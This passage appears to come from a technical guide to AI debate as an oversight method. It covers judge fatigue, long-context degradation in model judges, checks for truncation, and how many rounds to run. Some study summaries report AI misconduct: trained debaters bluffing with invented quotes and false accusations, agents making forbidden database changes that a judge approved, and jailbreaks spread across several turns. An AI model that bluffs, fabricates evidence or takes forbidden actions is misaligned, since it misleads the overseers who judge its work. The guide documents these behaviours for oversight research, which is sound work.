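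The figure of 1,550 applies when every judge contributes equally to both groups, so that differences in skill cancel out. If some people judge only early debates and others only late ones, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC. Here *m* is the number of judgements per person, and ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike one person's results are. With 50 judgements each and an ICC of 0.05, the value Andersson and colleagues used in planning, the design effect is 3.45 and the test needs about 5,350 judgements.

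A gradual decline is also harder to detect than a sudden one. If accuracy falls steadily from 88% on the first debate to 83% on the twelfth, most verdicts come from the middle of the session, where accuracy is close to the session average. A regression on position would then need about 4,000 judgements with known answers to detect the decline. Putting the known-answer debates in the first two and last two places, and filling the middle with ordinary work, reduces that to about 1,900, spread over some 470 sessions.

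*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how language researchers use people to evaluate long texts, and found that they very rarely calculated the sample size in advance. A project that can afford only 300 judgements can still run the test, but it should report the range of declines that its data cannot rule out.

### Telling fatigue from its look-alikes

Judges can learn as they tire, so the two effects can cancel out and leave accuracy flat. Data from several sessions can separate them, because experience accumulates across sessions while position within a session resets after each break. A judge who improves from Monday to Friday but becomes less accurate within each day is both learning and tiring. Practice debates before the test get judges through the period of fastest learning, and withholding the correct answers during the test slows the learning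 that remains.

Experimenters can separate fatigue from time pressure by varying the planned length of sessions, because fatigue depends on how much the judge has already done and time pressure on how much of the session is left. If judges are less accurate on the eighth debate in a session of eight but not on the eighth in a session of sixteen, they are probably hurrying to finish. Hourly pay without a quota reduces the incentive to rush.

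Boredom is the hardest to separate from fatigue, because it also grows with repetition. Halfway through a session, researchers can randomly assign judges to continue, rest for 15 minutes, or spend 15 minutes on a different but equally demanding task. If switching tasks restores accuracy as much as resting does, boredom is the more likely cause, and varying the work will help more than taking breaks.

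Random order should prevent late debates from being harder, but chance can still leave an imbalance in a small test. For some kinds of question, asking judges for an answer before the debate helps check for this. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessed claims about COVID-19 before and after reading, and their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate. If judges' first answers are as accurate late in a session as early on, but the debates improve them less, the judges are getting less out of their reading. The check doesn't work for QuALITY questions because nearly all judges start close to 50% on them.

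If judges may stop whenever they like, those who tire quickly leave early, and the late verdicts come mostly from people with more stamina. Average accuracy may then hold steady even though every judge's accuracy is declining. Comparing each judge's late verdicts with their own early ones reduces this distortion, and a fixed session length prevents it.

### Breaks, shorter sessions and more judges

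No debate experiment has established how long a judge can work well, and the nurses' decisions were about the same before and after a break. The main reason to schedule breaks is that they are cheap. A judge paid $35 an hour gets through about 17 debates in four hours, and a paid 15-minute break in the middle costs $8.75. If fatigue would lower accuracy by five percentage points in the second half, and the break fully restores it, the break prevents about 0.4 wrong verdicts, at roughly $20 each. If fatigue would lower accuracy by only one point, each wrong verdict prevented costs about $100.

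Shorter sessions with more judges cost more, because every recruit needs training. They make sense when the test finds a clear drop after a certain number of debates, or when transcripts are so long that a few take a whole morning. Extra judges also improve the test. People probably differ in how fast they tire, so 1,550 judgements from 31 people are better evidence about judges in general than the same number from five.

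Until a project has its own results on fatigue, it can keep the order of debates random so that fatigue adds errors evenly across debaters and protocols instead of favouring whichever came first. When a single verdict matters and the first judge read the debate late in a session, a second judge should read it early in one.

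## Testing whether a model judge can use a long transcript

Model judges do not tire, but their accuracy can still fall within a single long transcript. This long-context degradation is much easier to test for than human fatigue, because researchers can run the same judge on thousands of altered transcripts.

### Why fitting in the context window is not enough

A model can accept a whole transcript and still miss the right line in it. Most language models relate one part of a text to another through attention. For each token it processes, the model gives every token it can see a relevance score *s*, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

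weight of token *i* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*).

Every added token takes a share of the total attention weight. Suppose one token in a decisive quote scores 8 and all the others score 0. In a debate of 1,300 tokens, the decisive token gets 70% of the weight. In an input of 64,000 tokens, it gets about 4%, and its score would have to rise to 11.9 to regain 70%. Real models compute attention many times across many layers, and training can teach them to score relevant tokens much higher, so a longer input makes the task harder but doesn't make failure certain.

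Text that resembles the evidence lowers the weight on the evidence more than irrelevant text does. In the invented story about the pilot, the decisive line says that fuel was never the trouble. If the same 1,300-token transcript also includes ten tokens about a flickering fuel gauge, each scoring 7, the decisive token's weight drops from 70% to 20%. Adding irrelevant tokens instead would take about 11,000 of them to have the same effect.

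Where the evidence appears can matter too. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that the language models of the time answered questions best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of a long input, and worse when it was in the middle. Most of the rebuttals in a debate appear in the middle of the transcript.

A judge also has to combine passages from distant parts of the transcript. For example, it may need to notice that a line quoted in the third round refutes a claim made in the first, and that nobody answered that line in the fifth. A model can pass a test of finding single facts and still fail at this.

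### What recent models lose

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured these losses using documents generated from a database, which let software check every answer without a human or model grader. Roig tested 26 of the study's 35 models with both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of documents. Their accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points at the greater length. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 95% to 90%, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 67% to 38%. Only one model improved, and it was right less than 30% of the time at either length.

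Accuracy fell most on questions that combined several documents. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B answered 93% of both single-document and multi-document questions correctly. At 200,000 tokens, it answered 82% of the single-document questions correctly but only 61% of the multi-document ones. Longer collections contain more documents to combine, so some of that drop comes from harder questions. Longer debates, similarly, usually contain more claims to match with replies.

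Roig also asked about people and things that were not in the documents. GLM 4.6 invented an answer to 7% of these questions at 32,000 tokens and 72% at 200,000. A debate judge faces a similar task when one side never replies to a point, and a judge that invents a reply may give the verdict to the wrong side. The same model's overall accuracy was 93% at 32,000 tokens, 86% at 128,000 and 38% at 200,000. The small first drop did not predict the large second one, so a judge needs testing at the greatest length it will have to read.

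Roig tested only open-weight models, and the strongest closed models may do better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) included some of these and tested judging directly. It used LongRewardBench, in which the judge reads a long context and picks the better of two responses, so guessing would score 50%. The judges included ordinary language models and decision models, which output a probability for each option in a single pass without writing any text. Jev 1.14 and the much smaller Kev-4B are decision models. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for six of the 18 judges.

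| Judge | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 83 | 85 | 73 | 81 | 89 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 85 | 85 | 77 | 81 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 80 | 71 | 65 | 73 | 67 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 73 | 76 | 75 | 59 | 56 |
| Jev 1.14 | 78 | 66 | 67 | 61 | 78 |
| Kev-4B | 78 | 59 | 56 | 56 | 44 |
| Number of items | 59 | 59 | 48 | 41 | 9 |

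GPT-5.6 averaged about 81% and showed no steady decline. Without reasoning, its accuracy ranged from 73% to 89%, but groups this small would vary about that much by chance. Kev-4B fell from 78% to 44%, though the last figure is based on four correct answers out of nine. Its drop from 46 correct answers to 35 between the two groups of 59 is better evidence of a decline, and that drop had already happened by 8,000 tokens.

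The figures also come from a single answer order, so position bias could be distorting them. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, swapping the order changed 39% of Kev-4B's verdicts.

Rankings on ordinary judging benchmarks aren't a reliable guide to choosing a judge for long transcripts. Opus 5.5 scored 95% on JudgeBench and GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 84%, but GPT-5.6 was about nine points ahead on LongRewardBench. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.6's JudgeBench score by nine points but its LongRewardBench score by only one. Jev's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of GPT-5.6 without reasoning on all five of Subramanian's main comparison sets, but it was 10.5 points lower on long inputs.

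### When a debate becomes long enough to matter

A 900-word debate is less than a third as long as the items in LongRewardBench's shortest group and a small fraction of the length of Roig's shortest collection. Even the 3,000-word version of the pilot debate is only long enough to fall in that LongRewardBench group. If a strong current model gave the wrong verdict on the 3,000-word version, long-context degradation would probably not be the first explanation to check.

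A judge's input grows quickly once it includes more than one debate's speeches. Attaching a 7,000-token QuALITY story to a 1,200-token debate brings the total to about 8,000 tokens, the length at which Kev-4B had lost 19 points. If a project splits a hard question into 50 sub-debates and gives one judge all the transcripts, the judge must read 60,000 tokens. Disputes over what an AI agent did can also require the agent's full record. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had model judges read records of customer-service agents handling short conversations about flights and shop orders. In a sample of 120, the records ran from 2,500 to 26,000 characters, or very roughly 600 to 6,500 tokens.

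### Evidence from debates

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic et al., 2025) examines how models handle many linked arguments. The study used 19 debates, averaging 13 arguments each, from DebatePedia, an encyclopedia of arguments for and against various proposals. It also used the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, read the arguments as a plain numbered list and ranked them by strength.

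The researchers compared each ranking with a formal score calculated from the known links between arguments. Every argument starts with a score of 0.5. Supporting arguments raise that score and attacking arguments lower it, and both have more effect if they are well supported themselves. A correlation of 1 means the model's ranking matches the formal one, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

With plain instructions, the average correlation on DebatePedia was 0.11. It rose to 0.46 when the instructions included three worked examples that worked out step by step which arguments attacked or supported others. Sanayei and colleagues also divided the arguments into quarters by length. With plain instructions, the correlation was 0.42 among the shortest arguments, 0.11 in the third quarter and 0.24 among the longest. With the worked examples, it was between 0.63 and 0.69 in every quarter.

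Position in the debate mattered even with the worked examples. The correlation was 0.41 for the earliest quarter of arguments, 0.72 and 0.67 for the two middle quarters, and 0.51 for the last. This is the reverse of the 2023 pattern, with the middle doing best. But the figures are noisy because these debates were short, and each quarter of a 13-argument debate has only three or four arguments to rank.

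The play allows a rough comparison of debate sizes. With the same worked examples, the correlation was 0.43 for the act with 11 arguments, 0.28 for the one with 33 and 0.33 for the one with 39. Models were also worse at identifying which arguments attacked or supported which others in the longer acts. Given one worked example, they scored 0.71 in the shortest act and 0.51 and 0.56 in the others, where 1 would mean finding every link and adding no false ones. Three acts of one famous play are weak evidence about length, and the models are now old. The formal score also measures how arguments stand in relation to one another, not whether a judge would pick the true answer.

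### Why naturally long transcripts are a poor test

Comparing a judge's accuracy on a project's existing short and long debates may not show how well it uses long transcripts, because the long ones may be easier to judge. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) compared accuracy by length in *ObjexMT* and found that longer transcripts were easier. They gave six models transcripts of jailbreak attempts, in which a user spreads a harmful request over several messages to get it past a chatbot's safeguards. Each model had to state the hidden request in one sentence. Across four groups of transcripts, ordered from shortest to longest, average accuracy was 33%, 40%, 68% and 81%.

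One explanation for the trend is that short transcripts reveal too little about the attacker's goal. Kim and colleagues also noticed that attackers often restated their goal late in long conversations. But the models identified the goal in 81% of the conversations written by people and only 24% of those in an automatically generated set. If the two sets differed in length, that could have produced some of the trend.

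The length figures are also inconsistent. Kim and colleagues say the four groups are equal in size and the shortest ends at 1,500 characters, but they report a median of 688 characters for the whole collection. Across individual transcripts, the correlation between length and accuracy was slightly negative. Nearly all the transcripts were under about 6,000 characters, which is too short to reveal much about long-context degradation.

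Debates would have similar problems. More rounds may add evidence, and where judges decide when to stop, hard questions tend to produce the longest debates. Accuracy could therefore rise or fall with length even if the judge used every transcript perfectly. To measure how well the judge uses a long transcript, an experimenter has to keep the evidence the same and change only the amount of other text around it.

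### The padding and placement test

The test starts with short debates whose correct answers are known. The experimenter makes longer copies by adding neutral padding, which is text that doesn't bear on the question or favour either side. For the pilot debate, this could be descriptions of the moon base from the same story. The speeches stay the same, so the evidence and the balance between the debaters do not change. The padding can go between speeches, marked as extracts from the source, so that neither debater looks long-winded.

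To check that the padding is neutral, the experimenter gives it to the judge with the question and no debate, in both answer orders. Accuracy should be the same as when the judge sees only the question. A second set of copies can use distractors, such as passages about the fuel gauge that are compatible with both answers. If accuracy stays the same with the moon base descriptions but falls with the gauge passages, the judge is confusing similar passages, and removing unrelated text won't help much.

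The next step is to vary where the decisive quote falls. Moving speeches around would be a mistake, because a rebuttal makes little sense before the claim it answers. When Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the arguments in their debates without adding any text, the correlation for Llama 3 70B with the worked examples fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. It is safer to keep the speeches in order and move the padding:

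- Padding after the whole debate leaves the quote near the start of the input.
- Padding before the debate puts the quote near the end.
- Half before and half after puts it in the middle.
- Padding between the claim and its rebuttal makes the judge connect distant passages.

If accuracy falls only in the third version, the judge has trouble with the middle of the input. If it falls only in the fourth, the judge probably has trouble connecting arguments, and putting each rebuttal directly below the claim it answers may fix this. If the judge is less accurate on all four versions than on the original, it has a more general problem with length.

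The project should first test the greatest length it expects to use. If accuracy holds at that length in all four versions, shorter inputs are probably safe too. If it falls, the experimenter can try shorter lengths to find where the decline begins. Each copy needs judging in both answer orders, as in any other test of a judge.

Each long copy has a short original, so the analysis can count the debates on which the verdict changed. Suppose the judge is right on the short version and wrong on the long one in 30 of 200 debates, and the reverse happens in 10. Accuracy has then fallen by 10 percentage points. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results, compares the 30 with the 10 and ignores the other 160. At these rates, about 155 debates would give an 80% chance of detecting the fall, while a comparison of unrelated short and long debates would need about 250 of each. Running 155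 debates at 64,000 tokens, in four versions and two orders, takes about 80 million input tokens.

Padding only the debates that the judge got right in their short form saves money but exaggerates the effect of length. A model's verdict can vary between runs, so some of those correct verdicts were lucky, and accuracy on the selected debates would fall on a second run even without padding. An experimenter who selects debates this way should run the short versions again and compare the long versions with that second run.

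Asking the judge to copy the quote that decided its verdict helps explain its errors. Software can then check whether the quote is in the transcript. A judge that picks "fuel" and copies a line about the gauge may have missed the decisive line. One that copies the decisive line and still picks "fuel" has found the evidence but weighed it badly, so a shorter input may not help. If the quote appears nowhere in the transcript, the judge has made it up, and testers should record how often this happens at each transcript length.

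The test should use the same settings as real use, including the temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies between runs. Experimenters often set a judge's temperature to zero to make its verdicts repeatable. But Roig found that on long inputs, nearly every model that got stuck repeating itself did so most often at zero and least often at 1. A model stuck this way may never finish its answer, so unfinished answers should be counted separately from wrong ones.

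Repeatable verdicts don't show that a judge has used the transcript. Im's main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict twice on 98% of 2,160 records, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56%. In a smaller sample labelled by people, it approved all 11 cases in which the agent had made a forbidden change to a database, and it still approved all 11 after Im added the company's policy to the judge's instructions. Those records were short for current models, so the failure probably had little to do with length. Testing the judge on the unpadded version first would reveal this kind of weakness.

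### Checking that the whole transcript arrives

A judge can also miss evidence because software removed it from the input. In Im's main experiment, the software kept only the first 600 characters of each result from the agent's tools. If the whole record was still longer than 12,000 characters, the software replaced the middle with a short marker. This affected 57 of the 120 records in the labelled sample. When Im gave the judge the full text of all 120, only eight verdicts changed, and agreement with the human labels moved by at most two percentage points.

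Truncation did little harm there because the judge was missing the forbidden changes anyway. In a debate, it could remove the deciding argument. At about six characters a word, the 3,000-word pilot transcript has 18,000 characters. A 12,000-character limit that kept equal amounts from each end would delete the middle third. If the five rounds were equal in length, the cut would remove all of round three, including the honest debater's quote. The judge would still see both opening cases and both closing speeches, and the truncation marker would be the only obvious sign of a problem.

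Some systems reject long inputs instead of cutting them. Two of Subramanian's decision models, d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1, accept only 32,000 tokens. Both scored 0% in the 64,000-token group because the analysis counted rejected items as wrong. They were right on 74% and 70% of the items they answered, but their overall scores, both about 46%, make them look worse than a coin toss. A project should report the share of transcripts that received a verdict alongside the accuracy of those verdicts.

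The simplest check for truncation is to save the exact text sent to the model. The provider's reported token count should also match the project's own count for that text. If either is unavailable, the experimenter can put a different code word near the beginning, middle and end of a few transcripts and ask the judge to repeat all three. A missing word suggests that part of the text did not arrive. Repeating all three shows only that the judge could read those places. It may still fail to weigh a rebuttal there, which is much harder than repeating an odd word.

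### Full reading and its alternatives

Giving the judge the full transcript leaves nothing out, and for ordinary debates of a thousand words or so there is little reason to do anything else. Reading much longer inputs in full takes more compute, and whether it works depends on how well the judge does on the padding test. If the judge does badly, a project can switch to a stronger model or give the judge less to read.

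Retrieval can reduce the judge's reading by showing it only the passages a search selects. Subramanian suggests this for smaller decision models but did not test it. The search can miss evidence that shares few words with the question. For example, if the story said "she could have made the trip twice" without mentioning fuel, a keyword search for "fuel" would miss that line. Retrieval can also return a claim without its rebuttal. Selecting each claim with all its replies reduces that risk but gives the judge more to read.

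Debate over a text the judge can't see is a form of retrieval, because the debaters choose which passages the judge sees. Unlike an ordinary search tool, each debater has a reason to quote what the other leaves out. But the judge still depends on the honest debater to find the right passage.

Summaries make the input shorter still, but whoever writes the summary decides what matters before the judge does. Im describes an automatic checker that reviewed each database change proposed by some agents. The checker read a digest of the last 20 messages, with each message cut to 800 characters. If the digest exceeded 6,000 characters, it was reduced to the last eight messages. The checker rejected one valid request after the digest left out an order's status, which began at character 950 of a message. It rejected another after the digest dropped the messages in which the customer had proved their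 identity.

A model that writes the summary may do better than a fixed cut-off, but it has to read the long input first, so its performance can degrade in the same way as the judge's. It can also paraphrase away the exact words that a dispute depends on. A safer summary keeps every verified quote word for word and gives the location of each argument in the transcript so the judge can look it up.

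Speech-by-speech judging avoids a single long input by having the judge take notes on each speech in turn. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 system by Liang and colleagues that evaluates each speech using its analysis of the earlier ones instead of the full debate history, which keeps each step short enough for most models. Sternlicht and colleagues had 23 models rate the quality of 631 individual speeches, which averaged 614 words. The best models agreed with individual human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, though models with fewer than seven billion parameters did consistently worse. Models can clearly handle speeches of this length, but agreement about quality does not prove that a model can tell which side is right.

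The weakness of this method is that the judge has to decide what to write down before knowing what will matter. In the first round of the pilot debate, the judge might note that "the pilot checks the fuel gauge" and leave out the reading. If the debaters argue over the reading in the fourth round, the notes won't help. A mistake in the early notes can also influence every later step. Letting the judge reopen earlier speeches before the final verdict would help with both problems, though it would require some extra reading.

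A project can compare all of these methods on the padded debates, because the correct answers and the location of the decisive quote are known. Tests of retrieval and summaries should first measure how often the quote and its rebuttal reach the judge. If they arrive in only 80% of debates, improving the judge won't recover the evidence missing from the other 20%. In real use, where the correct answer is unknown, a project can judge a random sample of transcripts both in full and in shortened form. A person can then read the debates on which the two verdicts differ.

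## Choosing how many rounds and how much text to show the judge

The simplest way to shorten a transcript is to end the debate sooner. In most experiments that varied the number of rounds, model judges did as well after one or two rounds as after more. The clearest exception is a training experiment in which an extra reply protected a weakened judge.

### What later rounds added for model judges

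Khan and colleagues ran the longest series, in which GPT-4-Turbo debated 400 QuALITY questions for up to six rounds and several model judges read the transcripts. Accuracy was highest after one or two rounds. The GPT-4-Turbo judge's accuracy then held steady, while GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. With two speeches a round and about 100 words a speech, six rounds come to 1,200 words, so the transcripts were short even for models of that time.

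Khan and colleagues still used three rounds in their other experiments. Three was the fewest that let a debater state its case, attack the opponent's case and then answer the opponent's attack.

They took the lack of improvement as a sign that the wrong side grows more persuasive as a debate goes on, but another of their measurements is evidence against this. When GPT-4-Turbo rated possible speeches for persuasiveness, its ratings fell from round to round for the wrong side and rose for the right side. However, it rated each speech against a one-line dummy reply, so the ratings don't account for what a real opponent would have said.

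Judges in consultancy became more accurate with more rounds. Khan and colleagues suggest that the judge trusted the consultant less after asking more questions. Both honest and dishonest consultants became less persuasive, which can still raise accuracy if the dishonest ones lose more persuasiveness. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones after one round. It rejects only 20% of the wrong answers, so its accuracy is the average of 90% and 20%, or 55%. If later questions lower the acceptance rates to 85% and 65%, accuracy rises to 60%. The measured advantage of debate over consultancy therefore depends partly on how many rounds the experimenter chose.

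Kenton and colleagues (2024) cut both protocols from three rounds to one and found no significant effect. Their debaters wrote at the same time, so a single round contained no replies. The result covered tasks with and without a text hidden from the judge.

Elasky and colleagues removed the replies more selectively. Their judge decided whether a proposed solution was correct after seeing either the full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening. In the three pairings of debater and judge where debate beat consultancy, the judge reached the same verdict with both versions 94% to 99% of the time. In the other two pairings, debate did not help, whether or not the judge saw the later speeches.

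The table gives their macro-F1 scores on programming problems for two judges reading the same transcripts. An F1 score combines how often a given verdict is right with how many of the cases that should get that verdict do get it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| What the judge saw | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.5-122B |
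|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Solution and its author's defence | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Solution and the critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The critic's opening raised the smaller judge's score by 0.185, and the remaining speeches lowered it by 0.013, a drop small enough to be chance. Elasky and colleagues also read some debates in which the judge rightly accepted a solution after the opening but rejected it after the full debate, even though both debaters said it was correct. The judge often invented a counterexample and made arithmetic mistakes while working through it. With simpler instructions, the smaller judge scored 0.847 both after the opening and after the full debate.

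Extra text without criticism did not help the way the critic did. When a second consultant wrote and defended its own solution, the 35B judge did not detectably improve, and the score of a smaller judge, Qwen3-4B, fell from 0.694 to 0.638.

A second round of debate harmed judging most in essay scoring. In *MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), one model described an essay's strengths on a single trait, such as organisation, and another described its weaknesses. A judge then read the essay, the exchange and some previously scored examples, and gave a score. The researchers measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large disagreements most.

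In the standard format, agreement averaged 0.52 after one round and 0.33 after two across ten combinations of trait and essay set, though two of the ten improved slightly. In a version that gave the judge two full threads, one led by each side, the average fell from 0.42 to 0.16. Agreement on the ideas trait in this version fell from 0.48 to 0.14 in one essay set and from 0.57 to 0.17 in the other.

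Keramati and colleagues suggest that longer debates go off topic and contradict themselves, but they did not test this. The roles may also be a cause, because the sceptic can mention only weaknesses and a second round pushes it to find more faults in an essay that may have few left. Each result comes from a single run. The judge was probably GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, since the one-round scores closely match those reported for it.

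Two related systems also gained little from extra rounds. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a critic and a defender argued about whether a chatbot's reply was harmful, and a few rounds gave most of the benefit. *ARGORA* (2026) describes a group discussion between models, without two fixed sides. Repeating the discussion up to three times brought no consistent improvement, and a single round often gave the best result.

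### When another reply helps

In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than 50 words, which left it little chance of solving the mathematics problems itself. They compared training with the solution alone, with the solution and a critique, and with the solution, a critique and a rebuttal from the solution's author.

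As training went on, the weakened judge's verdicts stayed closest to the truth when it saw the rebuttal and were furthest from it when it saw only the solution. The model being trained also solved more problems when the weakened judge saw the rebuttal, nearly matching its accuracy under the normal judge with only a critique. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the rebuttal gave no advantage.

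The transcripts suggest why the weakened judge needed a rebuttal. The critic had learned to bluff by inventing quotes from the solution or falsely claiming that its author had misread the problem, and nobody could point this out without a rebuttal. When there was one, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, although the author had also learned to use bold text, capitals and accusations. Kenton and colleagues see the improvement as tentative support for more rounds, but they had hoped for better behaviour from both debaters.

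GPT-3.5-Turbo, another weak judge, did worse with more rounds, but it judged under different conditions. It read debates by models that had not trained against it, and it could not see the story. If the honest debater failed to find a good quote, later rounds gave the judge more argument and little it could check. The weakened judge in the training study could see the whole problem and solution, and the rebuttal answered a specific false claim. A weak judge probably benefits from a reply that corrects something misleading, and may lose track when the reply only adds more argument.

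How much a later round can add depends partly on whether the judge can see the source. A judge who has the problem and the solution may need only a pointer to the faulty step, which a single critique can provide. A judge who can't see the source relies on the debaters for every fact, so a third round might bring the quote that settles the question. However, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no benefit from extra rounds even when the text was hidden, so the chance to present new evidence is not enough to make extra rounds useful.

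Extra rounds help only if the debaters use them well. Khan and colleagues told debaters that repeating a quote brought no advantage, yet honest debaters often repeated quotes from earlier rounds when they could have presented better ones. In 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest side failed to answer its opponent adequately, despite having three rounds.

In the two pairings where debate did not help, Elasky and colleagues measured how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the solution for itself. The later speeches raised this rate from 16% to 31% for one judge and from 25% to 53% for the other. But neither judge's overall score improved significantly over consultancy, probably because the critics were no better than the judges at recognising wrong solutions.

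Most of these experiments used debaters that had not been trained to debate. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether rebuttals are useful in training, even if they don't change the verdicts on a fixed set of transcripts. A debater that expects a reply has a reason to avoid claims the opponent can easily refute, and a critic that always has the last word can learn that bluffing works. A project that uses verdicts as rewards therefore can't choose the number of rounds from transcripts of untrained debaters alone.

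### Separating rounds from words

Adding a round usually adds text too. Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues (2024) and Elasky and colleagues all varied the number of rounds and the amount of text together, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's decline could have come from the extra exchanges or from having more to read.

Khan and colleagues also tested length separately, with human judges. All the debates had three rounds, with speeches of 80 to 110 words in some and 300 to 350 in others. The six speeches in a debate total roughly 570 words in the short version and 1,950 in the long one. At an ordinary reading pace, the long version takes almost six minutes more, which would cost about $3.35 extra at the judges' rate of $35 an hour.

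The test covered 32 questions and 578 judgements. Human accuracy in finished debates was between 86% and 92% across all the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, so more than tripling the words probably had no dramatic effect, but the test could easily have missed a moderate one. If the judgements were split evenly between the two lengths and between debate and consultancy, each length had about 145 debate verdicts. That is enough to reliably detect a fall from 88% to about 76%, but not a fall of five points.

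In a survey of 16 judges before this test, 56% said longer arguments were easier to judge and 38% saw no difference. In answer to another question, 44% said they would have liked more than three rounds. A longer argument may feel easier to judge because it leaves fewer obvious gaps, even if it doesn't help the judge reach the right answer. But 81% said they relied mostly on quotes, so some may have valued longer speeches for the evidence in them.

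Debaters' arguments can make a model judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo debates containing only quotes, only arguments, or both. It was most accurate with quotes alone, because the arguments helped the wrong side explain its quotes away. They kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find them more natural to read. A project with a model judge could test a quotes-only version before adding rounds.

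A cleaner comparison needs four versions of each debate:

| | 600 words in total | 1,800 words in total |
|---|---|---|
| One round | Two speeches of 300 words | Two speeches of 900 words |
| Three rounds | Six speeches of 100 words | Six speeches of 300 words |

If six speeches of 100 words lead to better verdicts than two of 300, the chance to reply is helping. If two speeches of 900 words do better than two of 300, the extra text is helping, perhaps because it contains more evidence. Counting the different verified quotes in each version tests this. None of the experiments above varied the number of rounds while keeping the total word count fixed, and the largest recent human experiment, by Carro and colleagues, used three rounds throughout.

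### Choosing a number

The evidence supports keeping debates short by default. When one model proposes a solution, the judge should see the solution and one independent critique. When two debaters defend opposing answers, each should make an opening statement and then criticise the other's once, so that neither has an advantage. These two rounds total about 400 words if each speech is 100 words.

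Another round is worth adding if

gain in accuracy × cost of a wrong verdict > cost of the extra round.

The project uses questions with known answers to choose one length for all its debates. By contrast, the per-round penalty that Michael and colleagues used helps a judge decide when to stop a particular debate.

Suppose an extra round costs $1.17 in judging time (two minutes at $35 an hour) and a wrong verdict costs the project $100. The round is then worth adding only if it raises accuracy by at least 1.17/100, or about 1.2 percentage points.

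The project generates four-round debates on 300 questions with known answers. Judges read two rounds and give a verdict, then do the same after the third round and again after the fourth. The invented results are:

| Rounds read | Judge accuracy | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts lost | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.0% | – | – | – |
| 3 | 84.0% | 24 | 12 | +4.0 |
| 4 | 84.7% | 10 | 8 | +0.7 |

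The third round prevents four wrong verdicts per 100 debates. This saves $4.00 a debate and costs $1.17 in reading, a net gain of $2.83. The fourth round saves about $0.67 a debate, less than it costs, so the project should use three rounds.

These estimates are uncertain. The 95% interval for the third round's gain runs from about 0.1 to 7.9 points, so the round is probably worthwhile, but the true gain could be below the required 1.2. The fourth round's interval runs from about −2.1 to 3.4 points, so a useful gain is still possible. When the result is this unclear, the shorter debate is the safer choice because it is certain to take less time to read.

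The pilot is expensive too. At 16 minutes per four-round debate, judging 300 debates costs about $2,800. The project would need to judge about 1,000 more debates with the better format to recover that cost. A smaller project should probably keep the two-round default.

Collecting several verdicts from one reading saves money, but people may stick to an answer they have already given, which would hide some of the value of later rounds. Giving a few of the full debates to judges who answer only at the end would show whether this happens. A model judge should evaluate each debate length in a separate run with a fresh context.

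Cutting a long debate short can also make short debates look less effective than they would be if the debaters had planned for the length. In the pilot story, the honest debater saves the decisive line about fuel for the third round, but might have quoted it in the first if they had known there would be only two. The experimenter should therefore tell the debaters that the debate may end after any round, or generate separate debates for each length.

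An extra 200 words, or about 260 tokens, cost roughly a tenth of a cent for a model judge to read at $5 per million tokens. Generating the speeches costs more, especially if the debater writes 16 versions of each and keeps the most persuasive, as in Khan and colleagues' experiments. The main question is whether an extra round raises accuracy, and whether the same money would do more elsewhere. Khan and colleagues gained four percentage points by having GPT-4-Turbo judge each transcript three times and taking the majority verdict. A stronger judge is another option, since the 122B judge scored 0.14 higher than the 35B one when both saw only the solution.

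Judging software should record every answer it fails to read, because these failures can look like an effect of the number of rounds. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), pairs of model judges exchanged up to three rounds of rebuttals about which of two responses was better. When the small model Qwen3-1.7B was paired with the much stronger GLM-5.1, measured accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points after the first round. But the software counted an unreadable first answer as a vote for response A and kept the previous verdict when a later answer was unreadable. It did not record how often either happened, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the discussion.

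A project can reserve a third round for debates that still need one. Lin and colleagues ended a debate early when the two sides reached similar conclusions or began to repeat themselves. A project could similarly stop a debate when a round adds no new quote and answers no outstanding objection. It should first test this rule on debates with known answers, because a losing debater may repeat old points to end the debate before the opponent can reply.

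A project that uses the judge's verdicts as rewards has to compare debate formats throughout training. It can train one copy of the model with a single critique and another with a critique and a rebuttal, and regularly check the judge's verdicts against known answers. If the judge's accuracy falls with the critique alone but not with the rebuttal added, the extra round is worth keeping, even if it made no difference at the start of training.

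## Testing a judge for verbosity bias

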